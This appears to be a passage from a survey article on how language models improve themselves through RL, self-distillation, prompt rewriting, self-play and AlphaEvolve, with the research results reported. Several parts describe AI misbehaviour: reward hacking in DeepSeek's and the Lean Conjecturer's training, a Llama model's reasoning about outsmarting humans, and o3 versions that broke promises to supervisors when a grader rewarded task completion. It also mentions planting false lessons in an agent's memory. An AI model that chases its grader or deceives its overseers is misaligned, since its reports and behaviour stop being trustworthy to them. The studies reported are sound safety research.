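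Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in their controlled experiment when they changed the setting of arithmetic problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the calculations the same. RL failed to carry the skill over when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining, but produced strong gains at 1 percent. Large models are pretrained on many more subjects, which gives RL more to build on. But the arithmetic problems still had exact answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model that gets better at arithmetic also gives better legal advice.

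R1's large gains on open-ended requests came from other kinds of feedback. DeepSeek added examples of writing and conversation, then ran a second stage of RL that combined automatic checks with reward models. Scores rose to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and 92.3 on Arena-Hard. But DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell.

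## Self-distillation: learning more from each attempt

DeepSeek's program could score an answer quickly, but it gave only a single number for thousands of tokens of reasoning. Even when checking is fast, the model can't learn more from an attempt than the feedback contains.

### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord measures this limit in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, learning whether it passed provides on average

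H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1. An attempt of 10,000 tokens with a 50 percent chance of success therefore yields 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. With a 1 percent chance, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A success would be surprising and worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure is worth about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain anyway.

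In pretraining, every token provides a signal. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that the next token still provides about 3 bits once a model predicts text well. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide about 30,000 bits, compared with at most 1 bit from the attempt. The gap widens for AI agents, which may need a million tokens for a single long task. Ord suspects that RL therefore produces deep but narrow skills. DeepMind's early game-playing agents fit this pattern, since training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

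Ord also gives reasons not to take the count too literally. It is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL. Bits also differ in value. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

A model can improve a lot from little information. R1-Zero's 5.3 million checks for correctness provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte, yet its accuracy on AIME rose fivefold, probably because pretraining had already supplied most of the skills. Learning few bits per token also doesn't mean that returns will diminish. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, it would be inefficient, but each doubling of computation could help as much as the last.

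Whether returns diminish is an empirical question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on RL and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

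### From one score to a signal for every token

Code tests usually produce more than a pass or a fail. They may report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it, but ordinary RL discards this text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which learns from it. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher, whereas in SDPO the teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt.

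In one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then gets the question again with the feedback and, without writing a new answer, recomputes the probability of each token in its original one. Most of the probabilities barely change, but "+ 1" becomes much less likely, because Python's range stops just before its second number, so the "+ 1" is what includes n.

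Training moves the model without feedback towards these new probabilities by reducing

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here *x* is the question, *f* is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token *t*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance used in the section on InstructGPT. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore feedback.

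Suppose that after "n" the student gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, and that the teacher, given the feedback, reverses these numbers. The loss at this position is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. The loss is zero where the student and teacher agree. The advantage of each possible token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is about −2.2 for "+" and +2.2 for the bracket. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), DeepSeek's method, would instead give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct ones.

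If another attempt at the same question has succeeded, SDPO can show that attempt to the teacher. This works even when the checker only reports a pass or a fail, but Ord's limit still applies because the checker provides at most one bit per attempt. The extra numbers per token don't necessarily add information, since the detail comes from the model's own judgment of where the failed answer went wrong.

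Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 27.9 to 48.8 percent with SDPO and to 41.2 percent with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tasks that involve calling software tools, where the checker only reported whether an answer was right, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent, though GRPO did better in biology. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

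SDPO can also learn before any attempt has succeeded, when GRPO gets no signal. The researchers tested this on nine problems, each of which the base model had less than a 3 percent chance of solving in 64 attempts. Given 2,750 attempts at each problem, SDPO found a solution 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling from an unchanged model and 35.6 percent for keeping the earlier feedback in the prompt without changing the weights.

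The method needs a model that can interpret feedback. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The method also needs a teacher that changes slowly. When the teacher was always the latest model, accuracy peaked at 36.1 percent and training eventually broke down, while a teacher kept fixed from the start reached 48.8 percent.

### Better on old problems, worse on new ones

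A serious weakness of the coding result is that SDPO was evaluated on the same 131 problems it trained on, with only half of each problem's tests held back. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. Over 200 training steps, GRPO raised three models' scores on the new problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

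On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO after 80 steps, as in the original study. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on the two Qwen3 models, but not on the third model. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one science subject lowered its average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction in which each method first moves the weights with the direction that would improve performance on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B on code, it was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. GRPO's updates varied a lot from run to run. SDPO's were nearly identical, so self-distillation did provide a precise signal, as expected, but it moved the weights away from the direction that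 would improve performance.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. A teacher that has seen the solution expresses little uncertainty, and the student learns to write with the same confidence without having the solution that justified it. A reasoning model given maths problems without help wrote answers that averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 180 words such as "wait" and "perhaps". With the full solution in the prompt, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 9 such words.

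To test this, they trained the model on 800 answers written with the solution in view, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. Training on 800 answers written without help lowered it only to 51.0 percent. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the damage came from the style of reasoning. Kim and colleagues think a confident style does little harm when the training tasks closely resemble the test, as in chemistry, but hurts on varied or unfamiliar problems, where a model needs to detect its mistakes.

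Some of the reported gains may not come from the extra information. In a related method, on-policy self-distillation, the teacher sees a reference solution. When Adhinarta and colleagues replaced it with the solution to a different problem, Qwen3-8B's average on three maths contests barely changed, from 33.1 to 33.2 percent. When the teacher saw no solution, the average was 44.6 percent. The teacher was also reasoning at length before answering, which the student didn't normally do, and the student had mainly learned to do the same.

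*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), Robert and Qader's review of self-distillation for maths, identifies the main failure as collapse, in which the model learns faster but explores less and gradually loses ways of reasoning about a problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this kind of training can fail to increase the reward and can settle on a worse policy than the best available one. It proposes a different loss, so the problem may lie more in current methods than in the idea of learning from error messages.

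### Rewriting the instructions

A model can also use feedback by changing its prompt instead of its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short instruction and tries it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the attempts, the scores and any error messages, and writes a better instruction. If the new instruction scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.

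To choose which instruction to revise next, GEPA picks at random from those that score highest in the pool on at least one task. This lets it keep refining an unusual approach even if that approach has a poor average score. Across four tests, this method produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the instruction with the best average score.

One of these instructions began as a single line asking for a search query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, which included searching for a whole region if the first document covers only one parish. The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO always used 24,000 attempts.

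| Test | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
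| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between instructions, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best ones. Instructions written for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a different company's model, by 9 points. But 24,000 attempts is a short RL run, less than half a percent of what R1-Zero used. The comparison shows that rewriting instructions works well when attempts are scarce, but it doesn't show which method would do better with millions. GRPO's lead on AIME may mean that good instructions can't replace mathematical skill.

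An agent that works for months needs to keep many lessons, and repeated rewriting can destroy them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that had built up 18,282 tokens of notes, with an accuracy of 66.7 percent. At the next step, its model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had achieved with no notes.

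Their own system, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of entries, each with a count of how often it helped or did harm. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, so no model rewrites the whole list and notes aren't suddenly lost. ACE beat other methods by an average of 10.6 percent on agent tasks and 8.6 percent on financial ones, and it could learn from the results of running its code, without an answer key. But the lessons can still be wrong. Tayal and colleagues warn that a bad note can cause mistakes in later tasks and that a good one can go out of date. Borovykh's trials, in which instructions did not reliably improve on harder tasks, suggest that drawing the right lesson is still difficult.

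Two of GEPA's developers have since helped combine it with RL. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternate between improving a set of instructions with GEPA and running six RL updates using those instructions. On three tasks, the combination matched the best result of RL alone in a third to about 70 percent of the training steps, then surpassed it. On a hard version of HoVer, the new weights and instructions together scored 21.2 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the weights alone and 10.6 percent for the instructions alone. In maths, nearly all of the gain came from the weights.

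The combination also helps when a model almost never succeeds. On an artificial task of finding a path through a network, RL alone made no visible progress for about 250 steps. With GEPA added, the reward began to rise around step 50. This was because the error messages showed where a path had failed, and better instructions produced the first few successes for RL to reinforce.

### Learning after release

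The models in these experiments learned one task and then stopped. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). Learning this way is called continual learning, and it has two well-known obstacles. Training on a new task can overwrite old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new.

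Forgetting can be mild. Hübotter and colleagues' model averaged 43.5 percent on four unrelated tests before training on LiveCodeBench, and 42.4 percent after training with SDPO or 41.8 percent with GRPO. But Adhinarta and colleagues found much larger losses after science training, so a good result on one task doesn't carry over to others.

Plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks, may be the harder problem. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with RL alone on maths and then on the hard version of HoVer. Its accuracy on HoVer fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned maths with the combined method did almost as well on HoVer as one with no earlier training. In a longer run, the researchers switched tasks every 200 steps, from checking claims to predicting the output of code and then to physics. On the code task, RL alone improved accuracy from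 18.5 percent to at most 21.1 percent, while the combined method reached 39.8 percent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the combined method's advantage to smaller changes in the weights, since the instructions hold much of the task-specific information. For the same reward, the combined method moved the model up to 70 percent less from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

A deployed agent also usually can't try the same situation 16 times. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) let an agent meet each situation once, store what happened and train on the stored records repeatedly. On the one adversarial task they tested, this led to less forgetting and more benefit for later situations than keeping the experience in the prompt. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues for leaving the weights unchanged. Its agents learned from feedback from ordinary work, and the lessons they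 stored also helped other models. This matters for a company that replaces its model every few months, because it can give the new model the stored notes but can't transfer the changes to the old model's weights.

None of this work has produced a model that learns throughout its deployment. Tiwari and colleagues' main test covered three tasks and 600 steps, while a widely used model would have to handle thousands of kinds of task, and some of its users would try to mislead it. Tayal and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a false lesson in an agent's memory can change its behaviour in later sessions.

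## Absolute Zero: the model writes its own tasks

An automatic check is useless without tasks, and DeepSeek took most of its tasks from exams and programming contests. That supply is limited, and a model learns nothing from problems it already solves every time. AlphaZero did not have this problem because each game against itself produced new positions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries a similar approach with language models. One model both writes and solves programming puzzles, and running the code in Python shows whether the answers are correct.

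### Three kinds of puzzle

Every puzzle consists of a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* = *p*(*i*). The model gets part of this and must work out the rest. In a deduction puzzle, it might get the median function from the first section and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and have to predict the output, 2.5. In an abduction puzzle, it gets the function and the output 2.5 and must find a list that produces it. Any such list counts, including 2, 3. In an induction puzzle, it gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and must write the function. Python also tests the function on the other half, so a function that only looks up the examples the model was given fails.

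The model can write a puzzle that is too hard for it to solve and still get a correct answer key, because the key comes from running code in Python. A model that judges its own answers has no such key. For deduction and abduction, the model supplies a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to find the output. For induction, the model takes an earlier program and adds new inputs and a description. The training software discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when it runs them twice.

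The training software also has to reward useful puzzles. It has the model attempt each new puzzle several times and calculates r̄, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward for writing the puzzle is

r = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and r = 1 − r̄ otherwise

A puzzle earns nothing if the model always fails or always succeeds, and 0.5 if it succeeds half the time. The formula gives the highest rewards to puzzles that the model rarely solves, with one success in eight attempts earning 0.875, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

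The model gets a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle correctly and −0.5 for a wrong answer. Badly formatted responses get −1 in either role. RL then updates a single set of weights for both roles. To encourage variety, the prompt for a new puzzle includes a few earlier ones and an instruction to write a different one. The process started from one example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

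### What "zero data" leaves out

The table compares models with 7 billion weights. The programming score is the average of three tests, the maths score is the average of six, and the overall score is the mean of those two scores.

| Starting model | RL training | Curated training problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0 | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
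| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 0 | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's best model beat every comparable one and finished 1.8 points ahead of the runner-up, Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two had different starting models. From the same starting model, training on the 57,000 curated maths problems scored 1.8 points higher than training on the self-written puzzles, a small gap given that Absolute Zero needs no collection of problems. The puzzles were about code, yet they raised the maths score by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while RL on curated programming problems raised it by only 0.65 points on average.

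"Zero data" refers only to the RL stage. The starting models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder could solve 80.5 percent of HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, before this stage began. Stronger starting models gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, which was much weaker at programming, gained 3.2. People had also chosen the three types of puzzle and the formula for the reward.

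Learning to write better puzzles is the part of Absolute Zero closest to recursion, because writing tasks is part of the improver, but it contributed surprisingly little in one experiment. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve puzzles but not to write them, it still reached 45.4, keeping 5.6 of the 7 points that the full method gained. Dropping two of the three puzzle types instead lowered the score further, to 43.3.

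### R-Zero: when no program knows the answer

Python can only settle questions about programs. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a model to write maths questions in ordinary language, where nothing supplies the answer automatically. They made two copies of a base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes questions. The other, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If *p* is the share of answers that match this label, the Challenger's reward is

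1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that are worded like others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers match.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. The maths score is an average over seven tests. Huang and colleagues checked the labels twice, once against GPT-4o's answers and once against Gemini's.

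| Round | Maths score | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not measured | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth made the model worse. The two checks used different samples and their results differ by up to 14 points, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the labels clearly got worse. This is hard to avoid with this design, because the Challenger is rewarded most when the Solver's answers are split, and split votes are the least reliable. The questions got harder, as Huang and colleagues intended. The Solver from the first round answered 59 percent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 percent of the third round's.

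Bad labels can't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, when 70.6 percent of its labels were right. The 4-billion-weight model kept improving until the third round, when fewer than half of its labels were right by the same check. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that scattered errors in the labels largely cancel out. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety by training only on their own output.

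They also tried using one model for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. The single model's labels were worse from the start, and its score began to fall after the first round. Absolute Zero may be able to use one model because its answers come from Python.

R-Zero may still be useful as preparation for other training. A model with 8 billion weights scored 56.8 when it trained on human-labelled maths problems after each round of R-Zero, compared with 53.2 when it trained on the human-labelled problems alone.

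### Why the new tasks stop helping

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) traces R-Zero's decline to repetition that its penalty misses. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within a single batch, so the Challenger can avoid it by reusing a question from an earlier round, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation. In the paper's measurements, the penalty fell during training while both kinds of repetition increased.

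Their version has a separate model translate every question into a short program with the story removed. It then penalises programs that resemble those from any earlier round, and mixes some old questions into the Solver's training. Qwen3-4B-Base was still improving after five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with R-Zero's peak of 49.1. But the labels still come from a majority vote, and five rounds amount to only 75 updates of the Solver, so the result shows at most that the plateau comes later.

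Perfect labels don't solve the problem either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, using the proof checker to verify its proofs. One copy of the model, the Solver, worked on 3,323 formal maths problems. For each one it hadn't yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier related theorem, and the Solver tried both. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to hack the reward by writing long, convoluted statements. Eventually, over 80 percent of them joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10 percent of the original problems. These theorems were hard enough to earn the reward but didn't help the Solver with anything else.

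To prevent it, Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance to the unsolved problem and for clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the product of the two scores:

R = R(difficulty) × R(guide)

A hard but pointless theorem therefore earns little reward. With the Guide, the theorems stayed about as short and simple as the original ones, and the Solver kept finding new proofs for 200 rounds. By then, this 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the problems than a 671-billion-weight version did in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes.

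A comparison with ordinary RL is fairer. The new method solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that RL never solved in 4 million attempts, though it took 8 million attempts.

The Guide made only a small difference. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the Solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the problems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. That 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the fit's 1.1-point uncertainty. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more, because a version with neither the unsolved problems nor the Guide did no better than ordinary RL. So the method still relies on people for a collection of worthwhile problems and for the Guide's instructions, which the researchers refined by reading generated theorems and looking for flaws.

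In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study when such a loop could keep going. They model mathematics as a graph in which related theorems are neighbours. They prove that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the graph is well connected and the task-writer moves through it by a suitable random walk. The result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do, so it doesn't establish that any existing model would achieve this growth. To counter the drift towards artificially complex theorems, Chen and Li propose choosing a more diverse set.

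Other groups have applied the idea outside maths and programming puzzles. *MM-Zero* (2026) has models create their own visual tasks. The average score on visual maths rose from 50.7 to 54.1 percent in three rounds, and performance was still rising after five. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes questions for a search agent, which matches or beats agents trained on curated questions. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimisation problems, which ask for the best plan under given constraints, and has optimisation software check the answers. Its model does about as well as the best models trained on expert data. The feedback here again comes from a program, which suggests that the approach can extend to any field with suitable software.

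### Training environments from public software

Puzzles of a few lines are poor practice for an agent that has to repair a large program, so developers of coding models build tasks from existing software. Their main source is GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. A proposed change, called a pull request, often contains everything a training task needs: the old code, a problem to fix, a working solution and tests.

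*Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how developers of several recent models used this material. IMAI-Thinking-1's developers started with 102 million pull requests, as mentioned in the section on DeepSeek-R1. Their AI agent packaged each project they kept as a container, a self-contained copy of the software that runs on any suitable machine. A model in training can work on the code inside the container, and the tests check its repair. Nemotron 3's developers followed a similar procedure. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers turned pull requests that fixed real bugs into environments, and added existing collections of runnable projects with tests and scoring scripts.

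This automates the tedious part, which is getting thousands of unfamiliar programs to run. People still wrote the software, found and fixed its bugs, wrote the tests and decided whether to accept the change. They did this for their own reasons, so the model's developers didn't have to commission the work. The agent that builds the containers is also often a stronger model than the one being trained. The process depends far more on people than Absolute Zero does, but it produces tasks that somebody needed to solve.

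Building the environment gets harder as the tasks get longer. One task in AppWorld, a test for agents, is to find a guest list in a file, fill in an email template and send each guest a separate invitation. Someone has to create a simulated file system and email program before a model can attempt this, and then write code to check that the right emails went out. Each attempt also takes much longer than a Python puzzle, so Borovykh stresses the need to run many environments quickly and in parallel.

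### Models that side with their grader

Zhao and colleagues noticed a worrying passage in their Llama model's reasoning, which included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage is weak evidence, and a more systematic concern is that a model trained on many automatically scored tasks may learn to work out what the scoring program rewards and do that.

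Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may do exactly what its developers want as long as the grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards it. Ordinary tests can't detect the difference, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed.

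They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. If R is how often a copy breaks the promise, the measure is

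gap = R(grader rewards completion) − R(grader rewards honesty)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The researchers describe both sides' preferences because a model given only the grader's might infer that everyone shared it. They put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in its prompt may recognise a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from one RL run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. A late version broke it 87 and 9 percent of the time, a gap of 78 points. The late version had broken the promise about as often as 87 percent before it saw any documents, so the gap came mostly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty,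 which made it keep most of its promises.

The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly preferred the grader's choice to that of users or leadership as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less, so it probably hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The researchers also trained three models to please the grader, users or leadership respectively, and the measure correctly identified whom each model favoured on short Python tasks. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

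This is good evidence that reward-seeking can increase during RL, but it comes from a single o3 run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The versions tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow because tracking the grader's preferences works in many environments. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts. If all of them are repairs to one program, training can reinforce habits that work only there. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 programs, a habit that helps with only one program gets little reinforcement, because only 100 attempts involve that program. Working out what the tests check may help with all 1,000. More varied tasks should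 strengthen a model's useful general skills for the same reason, so this argument doesn't establish which effect will be larger. The o3 experiment doesn't either, since it didn't compare varied training with narrow training.

Varying the tasks is also the usual remedy when a model has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut fails on some of the new tasks. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader would score well on those tasks too, so training on them would not discourage its reward-seeking.

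## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: searching widely with an automatic score

R-Zero and similar systems lost variety partly because each round built only on the latest model. Evolutionary search keeps an archive of earlier attempts, including some that aren't the best, and can build on any of them. The method is decades old. Researchers used to handwrite the rules for changing a program, but now a language model can read the program and suggest a sensible edit.

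### One round of the search

Suppose the task is to find the median of a million numbers as fast as possible. An evaluation program checks each candidate program's answers and measures its running time. The archive holds three correct programs. One sorts the whole list and takes 80 milliseconds. Another repeatedly discards numbers that can't be the median and takes 20. The third estimates the median from a small sample and then searches near the estimate, but its code is long and clumsy, and it takes 35.

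The search software first picks a parent program, partly at random but favouring fast ones. This time it picks the sampling program. It sends a language model a prompt requesting an improvement, which includes this program, its score and the 20-millisecond program as inspiration. The model changes the sample size and narrows the range to search. The evaluation program finds that the new version is correct and takes 15 milliseconds, so the software adds it to the archive. The next round can start from this version or any older one.

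A search that kept only the fastest program would have discarded the sampling program and never found its faster descendant. One common way to keep such programs is MAP-Elites, which groups programs by traits other than their score and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of these traits, so a long program might compete only with other long ones. Another common way is an island model, which runs several populations separately so that one early success doesn't take over all of them, and occasionally copies programs between them.

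The language model's weights don't change during the search. Everything the search learns is stored in the archive, so a bad edit wastes some computing time but does no lasting damage.

### AlphaEvolve's search for faster multiplication

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this method. The system used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. It could change a whole file, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, could change only a single function. It also needed only thousands of samples, compared with the millions that FunSearch needed from small models. It could also use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each program, spread over many machines so that each result didn't take days.

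AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. When applied repeatedly to larger matrices, it uses about 2 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method at each level.

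AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than editing a method directly. The program's score was based on the lowest number of multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact. The successful program came from 15 edits, which added random noise to encourage exploration and a penalty for numbers that weren't close to whole or half numbers.

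The starting point was already a working search program with a standard optimiser, though Google DeepMind (2025) described it as a "minimal code skeleton". For some other matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

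To test whether the archive helped, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that always gave the model the same initial program to edit. This version did clearly worse on both problems they tried. Removing the stronger model or the background information in the prompt also worsened the results, so the archive was only part of the reason for AlphaEvolve's success. The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

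### How much it sped up its own model

Google also used AlphaEvolve in its own data centres, where a job can get stuck waiting when a machine has run out of memory but still has processors free. AlphaEvolve found a formula of a few lines for assigning jobs to machines. The formula recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

Another result fed back into Gemini's training, which uses a matrix multiplication routine that splits large matrices into blocks. The best block size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing it that made the routine 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took up roughly 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about that much.

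If AlphaEvolve found another 1 percent saving in each of ten successive generations, total training time would fall by less than 10 percent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. A faster training run also doesn't make Gemini better at editing programs unless Google uses the saved time for more training. As a more direct route, Novikov and colleagues suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve has found.

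The effect on engineers' time was larger, since optimising the routine took days of automated experiments instead of months of specialists' work. This could speed up AI research more than the 1 percent gain, because those specialists can move on to other problems.

### What people had to specify

A user of AlphaEvolve must supply a starting program, mark which parts AlphaEvolve may change, and write an evaluation function that gives any solution one or more scores. For a mathematical construction, this function may be only a few lines long. For the data centres, Google used a simulator with records of past jobs, then checked the new formula on more recent jobs.

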